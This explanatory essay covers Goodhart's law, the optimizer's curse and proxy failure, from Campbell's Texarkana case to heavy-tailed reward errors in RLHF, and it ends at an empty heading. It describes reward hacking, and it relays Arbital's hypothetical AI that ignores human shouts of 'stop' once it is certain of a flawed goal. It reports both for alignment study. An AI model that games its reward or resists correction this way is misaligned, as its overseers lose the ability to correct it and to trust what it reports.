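# Optimising a proxy, long-run outcomes, and whether an agent can identify the best action

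## What is a proxy, and what does it take for an action to be the best one?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, police forces use the share of crimes they solve as a proxy for the quality of their policing, and AI developers use automatic scores as a proxy for the quality of a system's answers. Any of these can work well for monitoring, but problems start when someone optimises the proxy, which means choosing actions because they raise it. A proxy that tracked the goal while people only monitored it may then stop tracking it. Economists and many AI researchers call this effect Goodhart's law. It is one of several obstacles for any agent (a person, organisation or machine that chooses between actions) trying to identify the best action.

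Around 1970, private contractors used teaching machines and individual lessons in Texarkana schools to help children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. An outside evaluator then found that the contractors were teaching the answers to particular questions on the final test. The psychologist Donald Campbell described the case in a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011). The contractors' defence was that they had done the job, because the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, but most people still thought it was a scandal. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lose this value when the score becomes the aim of the teaching.

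### The basic terms

The *goal* is what the designer or agent actually cares about, which in Texarkana was the children's learning. Formal papers call it the "true utility" or "true reward". The *proxy* in Texarkana was the gain in test scores. The *optimiser* is whoever or whatever selects actions to raise the proxy. In Texarkana it was the contractors, and in machine learning it is a training algorithm.

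In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), a regulator faces a set *S* of possible states of the world. Each state *s* has a numerical goal value *G(s)* and a numerical proxy value *M(s)*. The regulator knows too little to act on *G*, so it sets a threshold *c* and permits only the states where *M(s)* ≥ *c*. Raising *c* is one way to increase *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard the optimiser pushes for a high proxy value. Other measures of this pressure include the number of candidates the optimiser searches through and how far its behaviour has moved from a trusted starting point.

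Manheim and Garrabrant speak of a Goodhart effect when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. This can happen without harm to the goal. They give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking generally. Scores on two tests may then correlate less well than they used to, yet the pupils need not be worse off. The term *proxy failure* refers to the worse case, in which pushing the proxy higher lowers the goal.

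The remaining terms come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The *reward* is the number the system receives as feedback after each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The *base policy* is the trusted behaviour that optimisation starts from. The *horizon* is how far into the future outcomes count. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay; at 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its full value.

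### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

Campbell (1969) published the idea before Goodhart did. In *Reforms as Experiments*, he wanted governments to test reforms the way scientists test treatments, and to drop the ones that failed. Governments would need indicators to judge the reforms, and he warned that these would tend to become "the goal of social action" in place of the problems they imperfectly indicate. He also showed that a record can easily change when the thing it records has not, and that some records are more susceptible to this than others. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, he also reformed its record-keeping, and reported thefts of under $50 rose sharply while the murder figures hardly changed.

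Campbell's law comes from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), the paper with the Texarkana story. Campbell wrote of "pessimistic laws", and his sentence makes two claims. The more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Popular retellings tend to leave out the second claim.

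Police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, show how pressure to improve a measure can distort both the measure and the work it is meant to track. Some forces came under pressure when the rate was low, and officers could inflate it by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. Campbell also described a more serious effect, on justice itself, which he took from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. A burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, since each confession raised the clearance rate, and Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, drawing on research by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, recounts a later example with both effects, in British hospitals facing a four-hour target for emergency patients. The hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them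 beds, and they kept patients waiting in ambulances until managers were sure of seeing them in time.

Changing the indicator does not necessarily help. Campbell drew on the literature about Soviet factories, where planners tried several measures of output. Nail factories made their largest nails when the target was weight and their smallest when it was the number of items. When the target was the monetary value of output, factories kept to a single product to avoid losing time on retooling. Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", though he took it seriously, and much of the evidence people cite for these laws is still anecdotal.

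Goodhart's remark was originally about monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, describes how it came about in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account reposted by a central-banking blog. In the early 1970s, central banks could not set inflation directly, so they began trying to control it by targeting a monetary aggregate, a measure of how much money is in the economy. Each country tended to choose the aggregate that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

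Goodhart proposed "Goodhart's Law" at a conference in Sydney in 1975. He stated that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous aside, and says he based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. The Lucas critique is a related but more rigorous idea in economics. It holds that people change their behaviour when the rules that govern them change, so relationships measured under the old rules may not survive the new ones. Goodhart thought his law somewhat more general because it also covers the authorities, who want to be seen to meet the targets they set and may ignore others' manipulation of the figures. Radix UK's *Big data* reports his later remark that he is better known for this line than for hundreds of more serious articles.

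The most quoted wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern rather than Goodhart. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, places it on page 308 of her article. Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, was writing about the spread of audit in British universities. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects one, the less people can learn from it about the student who holds it. She was following Hoskin (1996), who wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The physicist Michael McIntyre traced this history in a web note, McIntyre (2000).

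Campbell gave his warning in 1969, six years before Goodhart's Sydney remark, and presented a version of the 1976 paper in Hungary in May 1974. Manheim and Garrabrant say only that Campbell's law "arguably" has precedence, which seems fair because the two men made slightly different claims, Campbell's about people under pressure and Goodhart's about a statistical relationship used for control.

The change of wording matters more than who deserves the credit. In Goodhart's version, a relationship between two quantities will *tend* to collapse. Strathern's version is about a single measure and leaves out "tend". Taken literally, it implies that every target is bad. Goodhart can hardly have meant that, because, as *goodhart as epistemologist* points out, someone in his job could not have opposed targets in general. The name has since come to cover several mechanisms, including noise in the proxy,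 extreme conditions, careless intervention and deliberate gaming.

### Local and global optima

To optimise is to search, and a search can stop in the wrong place even when the measure is sound. Suppose a contractor has nine lesson plans in a row, each differing from its neighbours by a single change, and suppose that one term under each plan raises test scores by these invented amounts:

| Lesson plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
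|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in test score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

A contractor who starts from plan 1 and keeps every change that helps will move to plan 2, then to plan 3, and stop there because both neighbours of plan 3 do worse. Plan 3 is a *local optimum*, a point that no small change improves. Plan 8 is the *global optimum*, the highest point overall, but the contractor can't get there from plan 3 by single changes without going down through plan 5. If the contractor always moves to the better neighbour, starting anywhere from plan 1 to plan 5 leads to plan 3, and starting from plan 6 to plan 9 leads to plan 8.

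Someone who could compare all nine plans at once would choose plan 8 immediately. This more powerful search puts more pressure on the test score. Raising the threshold *c* also increases the pressure. Requiring at least 4 points leaves seven plans, and requiring at least 8 leaves two. Real problems have vastly more than nine options, and the searcher isn't given a table of them. An optimiser on a peak therefore often cannot tell whether a higher one exists.

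### Criterion, forecast and horizon

Besides the full table, deciding which plan the contractor should choose next requires a *criterion* for what makes one outcome better than another, a *forecast* of what will follow from each choice, and a *horizon* for how far ahead to count outcomes. People who call an action "the best" usually don't state any of the three, and any one of them can be wrong while the other two are right.

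The best next action can change with the horizon, even when the plans and the idea of a good result stay the same. Suppose the contractor is at plan 3, can make one change per term, and wants the largest total gain with no discounting. Staying put earns 6 points every term. Moving towards plan 8 earns 5, 3, 4 and 7 points in the first four terms, then 9 every term after that. Staying earns more over five terms (30 points to 28), but moving earns more over six (37 to 36). In both cases, the *greedy action*, the one with the highest immediate score regardless of what follows, is to stay.

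It is clearer to keep the horizon separate from the criterion, since two people can agree completely on what makes a good term and still disagree about how many terms to count. One could also treat the horizon as part of the criterion and count two requirements instead of three.

Even with a good measure and a six-term horizon, the contractor can choose the wrong plan if his forecast is wrong. Nobody has tried plan 8, and he expects it to yield 5 points when it would really yield 9. He therefore stays at plan 3 and misses the better total.

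The criterion can fail even when everything else goes right. Suppose plans 1 to 7 teach the children as much as their scores suggest, but plans 8 and 9 get their gains by drilling the questions on the final test, so a term under plan 8 adds only 2 points' worth of learning. Then plan 7 teaches the most. A contractor with the complete table and unlimited time will still choose plan 8, because he is comparing the plans by test score rather than by learning.

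A wrong proxy is a failure of this kind. The Texarkana contractors expected that teaching the answers would raise the scores, and presumably they were right. They may even have chosen well by their own criterion, which was their pay. But that criterion was wrong for the children, and better forecasting would only have helped the contractors increase their pay. Conversely, a perfect measure of learning is little use to someone who cannot tell which lesson plan will produce learning.

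### Why AI systems learn from proxies

In a few tasks, an AI system can train on the goal itself. A chess program can learn directly from wins and losses because the rules define winning and a computer can check for it instantly. Most of what people want from AI can't be defined and checked so easily.

One obstacle is that nobody can write the goal down. Training adjusts a system to increase some number, but there is no formula for a helpful answer, an honest summary or a well-designed program. People often recognise these things when they see them, but they can't state a rule that a computer can apply.

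The other obstacle is measurement at scale. A careful person might need several minutes to judge one answer, and training can require an enormous number of judgements. Some results also arrive far too late, since it may take years to learn whether medical or financial advice was good. Developers therefore use a measure that is quicker and easier to obtain. For programming tasks, it may be a set of automatic tests that the code must pass. For conversation, developers often collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model's score then serves as the proxy. This score is two steps removed from the goal, because the reward model only approximates the human judgements, which only approximate what people need.

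An optimiser works on the entire proxy, including the parts that don't reflect the real goal, according to the entry on Goodhart's law on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. When an AI system scores well on its reward without doing what the reward should measure, researchers call it *reward hacking*. Texarkana's contractors did much the same on one test, without AI. Manheim and Garrabrant single out AI because how much these effects matter depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, and AI can supply a great deal of it.

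## Why does selecting on a proxy pull it apart from the goal?

Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for whatever else raises the score. Some top scorers have a lot of what the selector wants and others had a lucky measurement, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism *regressional* and treat it as the most basic of four. The others are *extremal*, *causal* and *adversarial*. The four often occur together, but a fix for one may not help with another.

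### The four mechanisms

In the regressional case, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. A basketball coach who could see only height should pick tall players, because they are better on average. But the tallest candidate would probably not be the best, because height is only part of what makes a good player. Manheim and Garrabrant think any inexact measure has this problem. The coach can reduce it by finding a measure that tracks ability more closely. If he only wants to know how good his chosen player is, he can run a separate test with independent errors, since he didn't select on those.

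Extremal failures happen when selection goes beyond the range in which people learned how the proxy relates to the goal. Suppose *x* bags of fertiliser add *x* − 0.05*x*² tonnes to a harvest, and a farmer has never tried more than two bags. Up to two bags, the squared term removes at most a tenth of the gain, so "one tonne per bag" looks like a good rule. The rule predicts 20 extra tonnes from 20 bags, but the farmer would get none. The relationship can also change at some boundary, even if people understood it perfectly below that point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. The natural precaution is to move in small steps, and Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* recommends an outside check before going beyond the sampled range.

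In the causal case, the action changes the relationship between proxy and goal. A developer might choose a site for windmills using an accurate model of local wind speeds, then build so many that they slow the wind, making the model inaccurate. A cruder example is a teacher who alters the recorded grades, which raises the measure without improving students' learning.

Choosing between existing options without altering them avoids the causal problem. When people have to intervene, they can test whether changing the proxy affects the goal. Manheim doubts this is easy, because even randomised trials can miss effects that appear only when several changes combine. His example is a government that kills birds because they eat crops, overlooking that the birds also eat other pests. He expects AI systems to make such mistakes mostly after deployment, because designers usually allow only actions they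 understand during testing.

The adversarial mechanism requires a second agent with its own goals. In the usual story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The contractors in Texarkana responded similarly to being paid for test scores.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a subtler case in which nobody offers an incentive. Suppose an employer hires by interview score, which is competence plus polish, and an agency wants to place people who are loyal to it. The agency measures loyalty and polish relative to an average of zero, and sends candidates for whom the product of the two is high. Its list therefore contains loyal, polished people and disloyal, unpolished ones, and the average loyalty on the list is unremarkable. When the employer hires from the list by interview score, it removes the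 unpolished candidates and leaves mostly the loyal ones.

Keeping the measure secret can help against opponents who would otherwise game it, though probably less against very capable ones. In game theory, randomising a choice often helps against an opponent trying to predict it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category because it covers both outright deception and badly designed incentives, which may need different responses.

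### The best of 100 candidates

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose an employer wants the most able of 100 applicants and can judge them only by a test. Each applicant's ability *G* is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Variance measures spread, and its square root is the standard deviation. The test error *E* has the same distribution and is independent of ability. The score is *M* = *G* + *E*.

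The variances of independent quantities add, so the score has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the expected top score is about 1.41 × 2.51, or 3.55. Ability and error have the same distribution, and the employer sees only their sum, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The winner's expected ability is therefore about 1.77.

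The same calculation works for other numbers of applicants. The last column gives the ability the employer could expect from seeing ability directly.

| Applicants | Expected top score | Expected ability of top scorer | Expected ability of the ablest applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

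An employer who treats the winning score as the applicant's ability will, on average, expect twice the ability the applicant has. Selecting by score is still worthwhile, because an applicant picked at random has an expected ability of 0. A better test would also help. If the test errors had half the standard deviation, the best scorer of 100 would have an expected ability of 2.24, almost as high as that of the best scorer of 1,000 on the original test.

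### The optimizer's curse

Analysts in business and public policy often estimate the value of several options so that a decision-maker can choose the one with the highest estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that repeated estimates of the same option would be right on average. They called this the optimizer's curse.

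The estimate for the truly best option is right on average, and the highest estimate can never be lower than it. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best option's true value. The option the decision-maker picks can't be worth more than the best one. The highest estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as the true value of the option picked, and it is strictly higher whenever errors can change which option ranks first.

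Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, all worth 0, whose estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks it expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook passage that gives a disappointment of about 2 for 30 such options.

The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler traced the wrong figures to an error in their simulation. With a gap of 1 between the true values of neighbouring options, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported. With a gap of 2, it is 0.21, not 0.05.

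Disappointment and bad choices are separate problems. When all three options are worth 0, no choice is wrong, yet the disappointment is largest. With a gap of 1, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time but still gets noticeably less than the estimate.

Economists already knew of a similar effect in auctions, called the winner's curse. If an item is worth $10 to everyone and each bidder bids an unbiased estimate of its value, the winner will probably have guessed too high. The optimizer's curse involves one decision-maker estimating the values of many options, rather than many bidders estimating the value of one item.

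### A correction that can change the choice

So far every option has had errors of the same size. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia that covers AI alignment, gives an example where the sizes differ. Five actions are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the highest of the ten estimates will choose a bad action about nine times in ten, while someone who picks at random will do so only half the time.

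Adding more options can make this worse. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer’s curse* simulated a search in which some areas had noisier estimates than others. As the search grew more powerful, the average true value of the selected point fell, eventually below that of a random choice. A similar effect occurs in competition between firms, even without measurement error. In a 1991 model described in *A normative theory of luck*, the top performer among a very large number of firms is likely to be the one with the most variable results, whatever its average.

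Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, which treats each estimate as evidence about an option's value. The analyst begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution for what options of this kind are worth before anyone has studied them. The analyst also needs an *error model*, which says how far each estimate is likely to miss. Bayes' rule combines the two with the estimate to give a *posterior*, the updated distribution for the option's value, and the decision-maker chooses the option with the highest posterior mean. If the prior and the errors are normal, that mean is

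posterior mean = prior mean + *k* × (estimate − prior mean), where *k* = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance).

Suppose a foundation is choosing between two projects, and its prior for each has mean 0 and variance 1. Project A has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 3, so *k* is 1/4 and the posterior mean is 0.75. Project B has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.5, so *k* is 2/3 and the posterior mean is 1.33. The foundation should choose B. A would be the better choice only if its estimate exceeded 5.33. Under these assumptions, A still has a 29% chance of being the better project, but the foundation can't tell from the estimates whether it is.

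The correction removes the average disappointment because it conditions on what the decision-maker knows. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the decision-maker knows the estimate, not the true value. The correction uses the posterior mean, which is the average true value given the estimates, so it stays right on average even when the decision-maker uses those estimates to pick an option.

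A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* made up a test with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labelled 50. The other nine each held 45 coins, but their labels were off by the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice, and the highest label was 60. Anyone who chose the box labelled 60 would have got five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box held.

If all the options share the same prior and error variance, the correction lowers expectations without changing their ranking. The employer with 100 applicants would halve every score and hire the same person, though the correction would still help with budgeting.

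### When the correction fails

The guarantee depends on a correct prior and a correct error model. Suppose the foundation believes that A's error variance is 0.5 when it is really 3. It will then shrink A's estimate of 3 to 2.0, wrongly choose A over B, and again be disappointed, because it will receive only 0.75 on average.

One way to get a prior is to estimate it from the whole batch of options. In *hierarchical* modelling, the analyst assumes that the options' true values come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from the data, and shrinks the individual estimates towards its mean. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, says that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, and so did an overlapping article that the blogger published with a co-author a year later. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's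 Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply such shrinkage to A/B tests, the randomised experiments in which companies compare versions of a product. A hierarchical prior is only as good as the assumption that the options share a distribution, and a truly exceptional option at first looks much like an ordinary one with a lucky estimate.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, once claimed that Bayesian reasoning solves the regressional problem, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* A Bayesian with a wrong prior can keep making errors in the same direction even after seeing many outcomes. The usual guarantees against this assume that at least one of its hypotheses is exactly right. Demski thinks this is unrealistic, because the world is far more complicated than any model an agent inside it can hold.

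He sees more promise in *calibration*, which means that nobody could improve the estimates by systematically raising or lowering them. A foundation with good records might notice that projects estimated at 3 usually turn out to be worth 1, and adjust for this without knowing why. But calibration needs a track record, and unusually high estimates are rare, so the record is thinnest for the options that strong selection picks. *AISC team report*, from a research group at AI Safety Camp, similarly argues that the actions that look best usually lie far from the ones designers have data on, so the choice depends heavily on prior assumptions about how reliable the proxy is for those actions.

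Uncertainty about the goal may not offer much protection either. Suppose an agent gives 40% weight to the correct description of the goal and 60% to several wrong ones. An action that scores −1 on the correct description and +1 on all the others has an expected score of 0.2, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing, which scores 0. Demski concludes that in the worst case a description needs more than half the weight to be guaranteed any influence. He grants that the worst case is unlikely, because descriptions that fit the same evidence about what people want should agree on a lot.

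### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result "Goodhart's curse". As Arbital presents the argument, people try to give a powerful AI their values *V*, and it ends up with an approximation *U*. Even if *U* is unbiased for ordinary outcomes, it will be too high for some outcomes and too low for others. An AI that looks for very high values of *U* will tend to choose outcomes that *U* overrates, because these are common among the outcomes with the highest *U*. This can happen even if the AI doesn't dislike people or look for loopholes on purpose. A more powerful AI searches more possibilities, so it can find smaller and rarer errors.

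This also applies to the Bayesian correction. If the prior or the error variances are wrong somewhere, a wide enough search will tend to find options that benefit from the mistake. The foundation ranked project A first because it had understated the project's error variance. Among a million projects, a few such mistakes could easily determine which one ranks first.

Even if the AI is programmed to treat *U* as a provisional estimate and keep learning, the designers still have to define what it is estimating, according to Arbital. If that formal target is *T*, learning brings *U* closer to *T* but does not reduce any difference between *T* and *V*.

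In Arbital's example, *T* defines human values by reference to the human brain. An early version of the AI knows little about brains, so it treats people's warnings as useful evidence and holds back. Later it scans a brain in detail and becomes certain that feeding people heroin maximises *T*. Shouting "stop" no longer affects it because it believes it already has all the relevant information. The AI's uncertainty had kept it from acting on a mistake in the definition until it learned more about brains.

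The argument shows persuasively that strong selection favours overestimates. It is less informative about how much harm follows, which depends on how large the errors are and whether very bad outcomes can score highly. Arbital says that nobody had yet given a convincing account of the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse, and includes a counterexample from Garrabrant in which the goal and proxy are jointly normal and positively correlated. In that case, choosing the highest proxy score is still the best strategy and will probably yield a very high value of the goal.

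### More selection still helps when the errors are normal

The 100 applicants are a case of Garrabrant's counterexample. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that such cases aren't really Goodhart's law, because the proxy was imperfect from the start and gets no worse at the top. The numbers partly support this. An extra point of score raises expected ability by half a point, both in the top 1% by score and elsewhere. But the correlation between score and ability falls from 0.71 across all applicants to about 0.30 in the top 1%.

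In the example, the employer should still hire the top scorer and should still want more applicants. Going from 100 to 10,000 applicants raises the winner's expected score by 1.90 and expected ability by 0.95. This benefit depends on the errors being normal and having the same spread for every applicant. Heavy-tailed errors, which are very large far more often than normal errors are, can remove it altogether, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows for a common method of AI training.

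## When does more optimisation make the true outcome worse?

For the employer with 100 applicants, more selection still produced a gain, but the proxy overstated it. The optimizer's curse supports only the claim that a proxy will overstate the gain. Proxy failure, where further optimisation makes the true outcome worse, occurs only under certain conditions.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the difference visible. A language model has three possible answers to a question:

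| Answer | How often the model gives it | Acceptability (goal) | Reward (proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% an irrelevant quality that answer 3 has the most of. It looks like an excellent proxy on the model's ordinary output, where its correlation with acceptability is 0.88. Suppose a developer draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Expected acceptability is 0.74 with one draw and 0.84 with four, but it falls back to 0.74 with 19 draws and to 0.47 with 100, although the expected reward rises with every draw. The first few draws mostly replace answer 2 with answer 1. After that, extra draws mostly raise the chance that answer 3 appears.

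### When the proxy leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a state of the world as a list of features, and people want more of each. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy measures some of them perfectly and ignores the rest. Resources are limited, so people can't have as much of every feature as they like. Each feature also has a minimum value.

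One example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

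Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and every floor is 0. Total utility is 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement first raises utility, to 20 when all four features are at 5. But the proxy keeps improving until revenue and engagement are at about 7.07 and the other two are at 0. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start. In their own simulation, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level for every pair of features the designers might have chosen.

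They also proved that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its floor in that state. Suppose well-being were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free some resources without affecting the proxy, and spending those resources on ad revenue would raise the proxy, so the optimiser would not yet have reached the proxy's maximum. The argument requires only that the features compete for the same resources and that the optimiser can trade one for another, so it holds even if nothing in the optimiser's objective penalises well-being.

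This alone doesn't prove harm, because the floor may be tolerable or the omitted feature may not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore added a condition called *compactness*. It concerns the states that the available resources would allow if there were no floors. For any level of utility, the set of these states with at least that much utility must be closed and bounded. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that needs too many resources or is bad.

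They proved that compactness holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy can push true utility as low as one likes, provided an omitted feature is allowed to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are a natural reason for compactness to hold. Under some technical assumptions, compactness holds if the extra utility from each feature, per unit of cost, shrinks towards zero as the feature grows.

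### How much depends on the floor

Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* reduces the model to two features, *x* and *y*, which could be happiness and beauty. The goal is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone. Neither feature can go below 0, and limited resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. The proxy is highest when *x* is about 4.25 and *y* is 0, for a total of only 4.25.

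Whether maximising the proxy makes the total worse depends on the starting point. It lowers the total by 1.75 from (3, 3), where the total is 6, but raises it by 0.25 from (2, 2), where the total is 4.

The total can also peak before the optimiser finishes. Suppose the optimiser first uses up any spare resources and gives up *y* only when it has to. From (2, 2) it can raise *x* to 4 while *y* stays at 2, which lifts the total from 4 to 6. Raising *x* by the final 0.25 then reduces *y* to 0, and the total falls to 4.25. The optimiser ends slightly better off than it started, but it would have done much better to stop at (4, 2).

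The first of Neth's two objections to compactness is that it is too weak to explain why proxy optimisation makes things worse. His example satisfies compactness, yet an optimiser that starts at (2, 2) ends with a higher total than it started with, because *y* can't fall below 0. The theorem predicts harm only if the lower bound is low enough, and in practice it may not be.

Neth also thinks compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. The set of states with utility at or above that limit includes every state, even those with arbitrarily negative features, so it is unbounded. But proxy failure doesn't require unlimited harm. Neth compresses the utility *x* + *y* into the range between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than others. Compactness then fails, but the optimiser still ends up in the same bad corner.

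He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Since maximising the proxy puts all omitted features at their floors, it can't then lead to the best state.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its floor at the start, and the starting state is better than any feasible state in which that feature is at its floor. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

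In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point because *y* = 3.32 in the best state. Actual Balance fails at (2, 2) but holds at (3, 3), because no state with *y* = 0 has a total above 4.25.

Actual Balance is the more useful condition because it compares the outcome with doing nothing. It also needs only a ranking of states, so people who doubt that value has a precise numerical scale can still use it. Neth defends it by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. A university department might publish more papers by making each one slightly less significant, and that might be a good trade. But if the papers had no significance, no number of them would make up for it. This is plausible for many goals, though it has to be judged case by case and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

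These results all concern the limit, after the optimiser has pushed the proxy as far as it will go. Neth acknowledges that they give no rate, so they don't show whether the harm starts after ten steps or ten million. He adds that the true outcome may get worse from the first step. Predicting the timing would require assumptions about the route the optimiser takes, which the model deliberately leaves open.

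### What a penalty on distance can and cannot prevent

The employer's test left nothing out, and more selection helped because the test's random errors were normal and independent of ability. More selection can stop helping when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, which means that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. All other errors are *light-tailed*. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, whereas with normal quantities both tend to be fairly large.

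This matters for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common method of training language models to score well with a reward model. Developers worry that a model will drift into answers that the reward model judges badly, so they usually subtract a penalty for distance from the base policy. The standard measure of distance is *KL divergence*. If *P(x)* is the new policy's probability of producing an answer *x*, and *Q(x)* is the base policy's, then

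KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P(x)* log(*P(x)* / *Q(x)*),

and training maximises expected reward − *β* × KL, where *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this KL penalty can fail if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed. In that case, for any target reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

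For example, suppose that under the base policy an answer's reward exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A new policy behaves like the base policy 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time it picks answers with rewards above 1,000. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Another policy picks answers with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the base policy. It also adds at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. The same gain therefore requires less KL divergence when it comes from rarer answers with more extreme rewards. If the tail were light, with a probability of e^−*t*, both policies would have a KL divergence of about 10.

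If true utility is light-tailed, the huge rewards come from errors in the reward model. A policy with a small KL divergence from the base policy can then have a much higher average reward, but not a much higher average utility. A developer could see a high reward and a small KL divergence, both of which look reassuring, when the answers are no better than before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso call this outcome "catastrophic", meaning that utility ends up no higher than the base policy's.

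If the error and the utility are independent, both are light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the best policy's expected utility rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty.

The heavy-tailed theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso expect the outcome to depend on how training unfolds, and think a fixed cap on KL divergence is riskier than a penalty. With a cap, an AI can increase its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme. To stay within the cap, it must either exploit the error less often or let the quality of its other answers slip. When most of its reward already comes from the exploits, letting quality slip reduces its total reward less. This argument is informal, but it shows how utility could drift back to the base level while the reward keeps rising.

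*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a different measure of distance, Rényi divergence, which at orders above 1 gives much more weight to large increases in the probability of rare outcomes. At order 2, the policy that picks rewards above a million is now more distant than the one that picks rewards above 1,000, with a divergence of 18.4 compared with 11.5.

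Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting Rényi divergence limits the proxy reward if the tail of the reward's distribution shrinks at least as fast as exp(−*t*^*θ*), up to scale, for some positive *θ*. This condition includes many heavy tails, but not power laws such as 1/*t*³. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to a trusted "gold" reward than KL penalties did. The theorem covers only the proxy, so it doesn't guarantee that the true outcome improves.

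### What the rewards of real models look like

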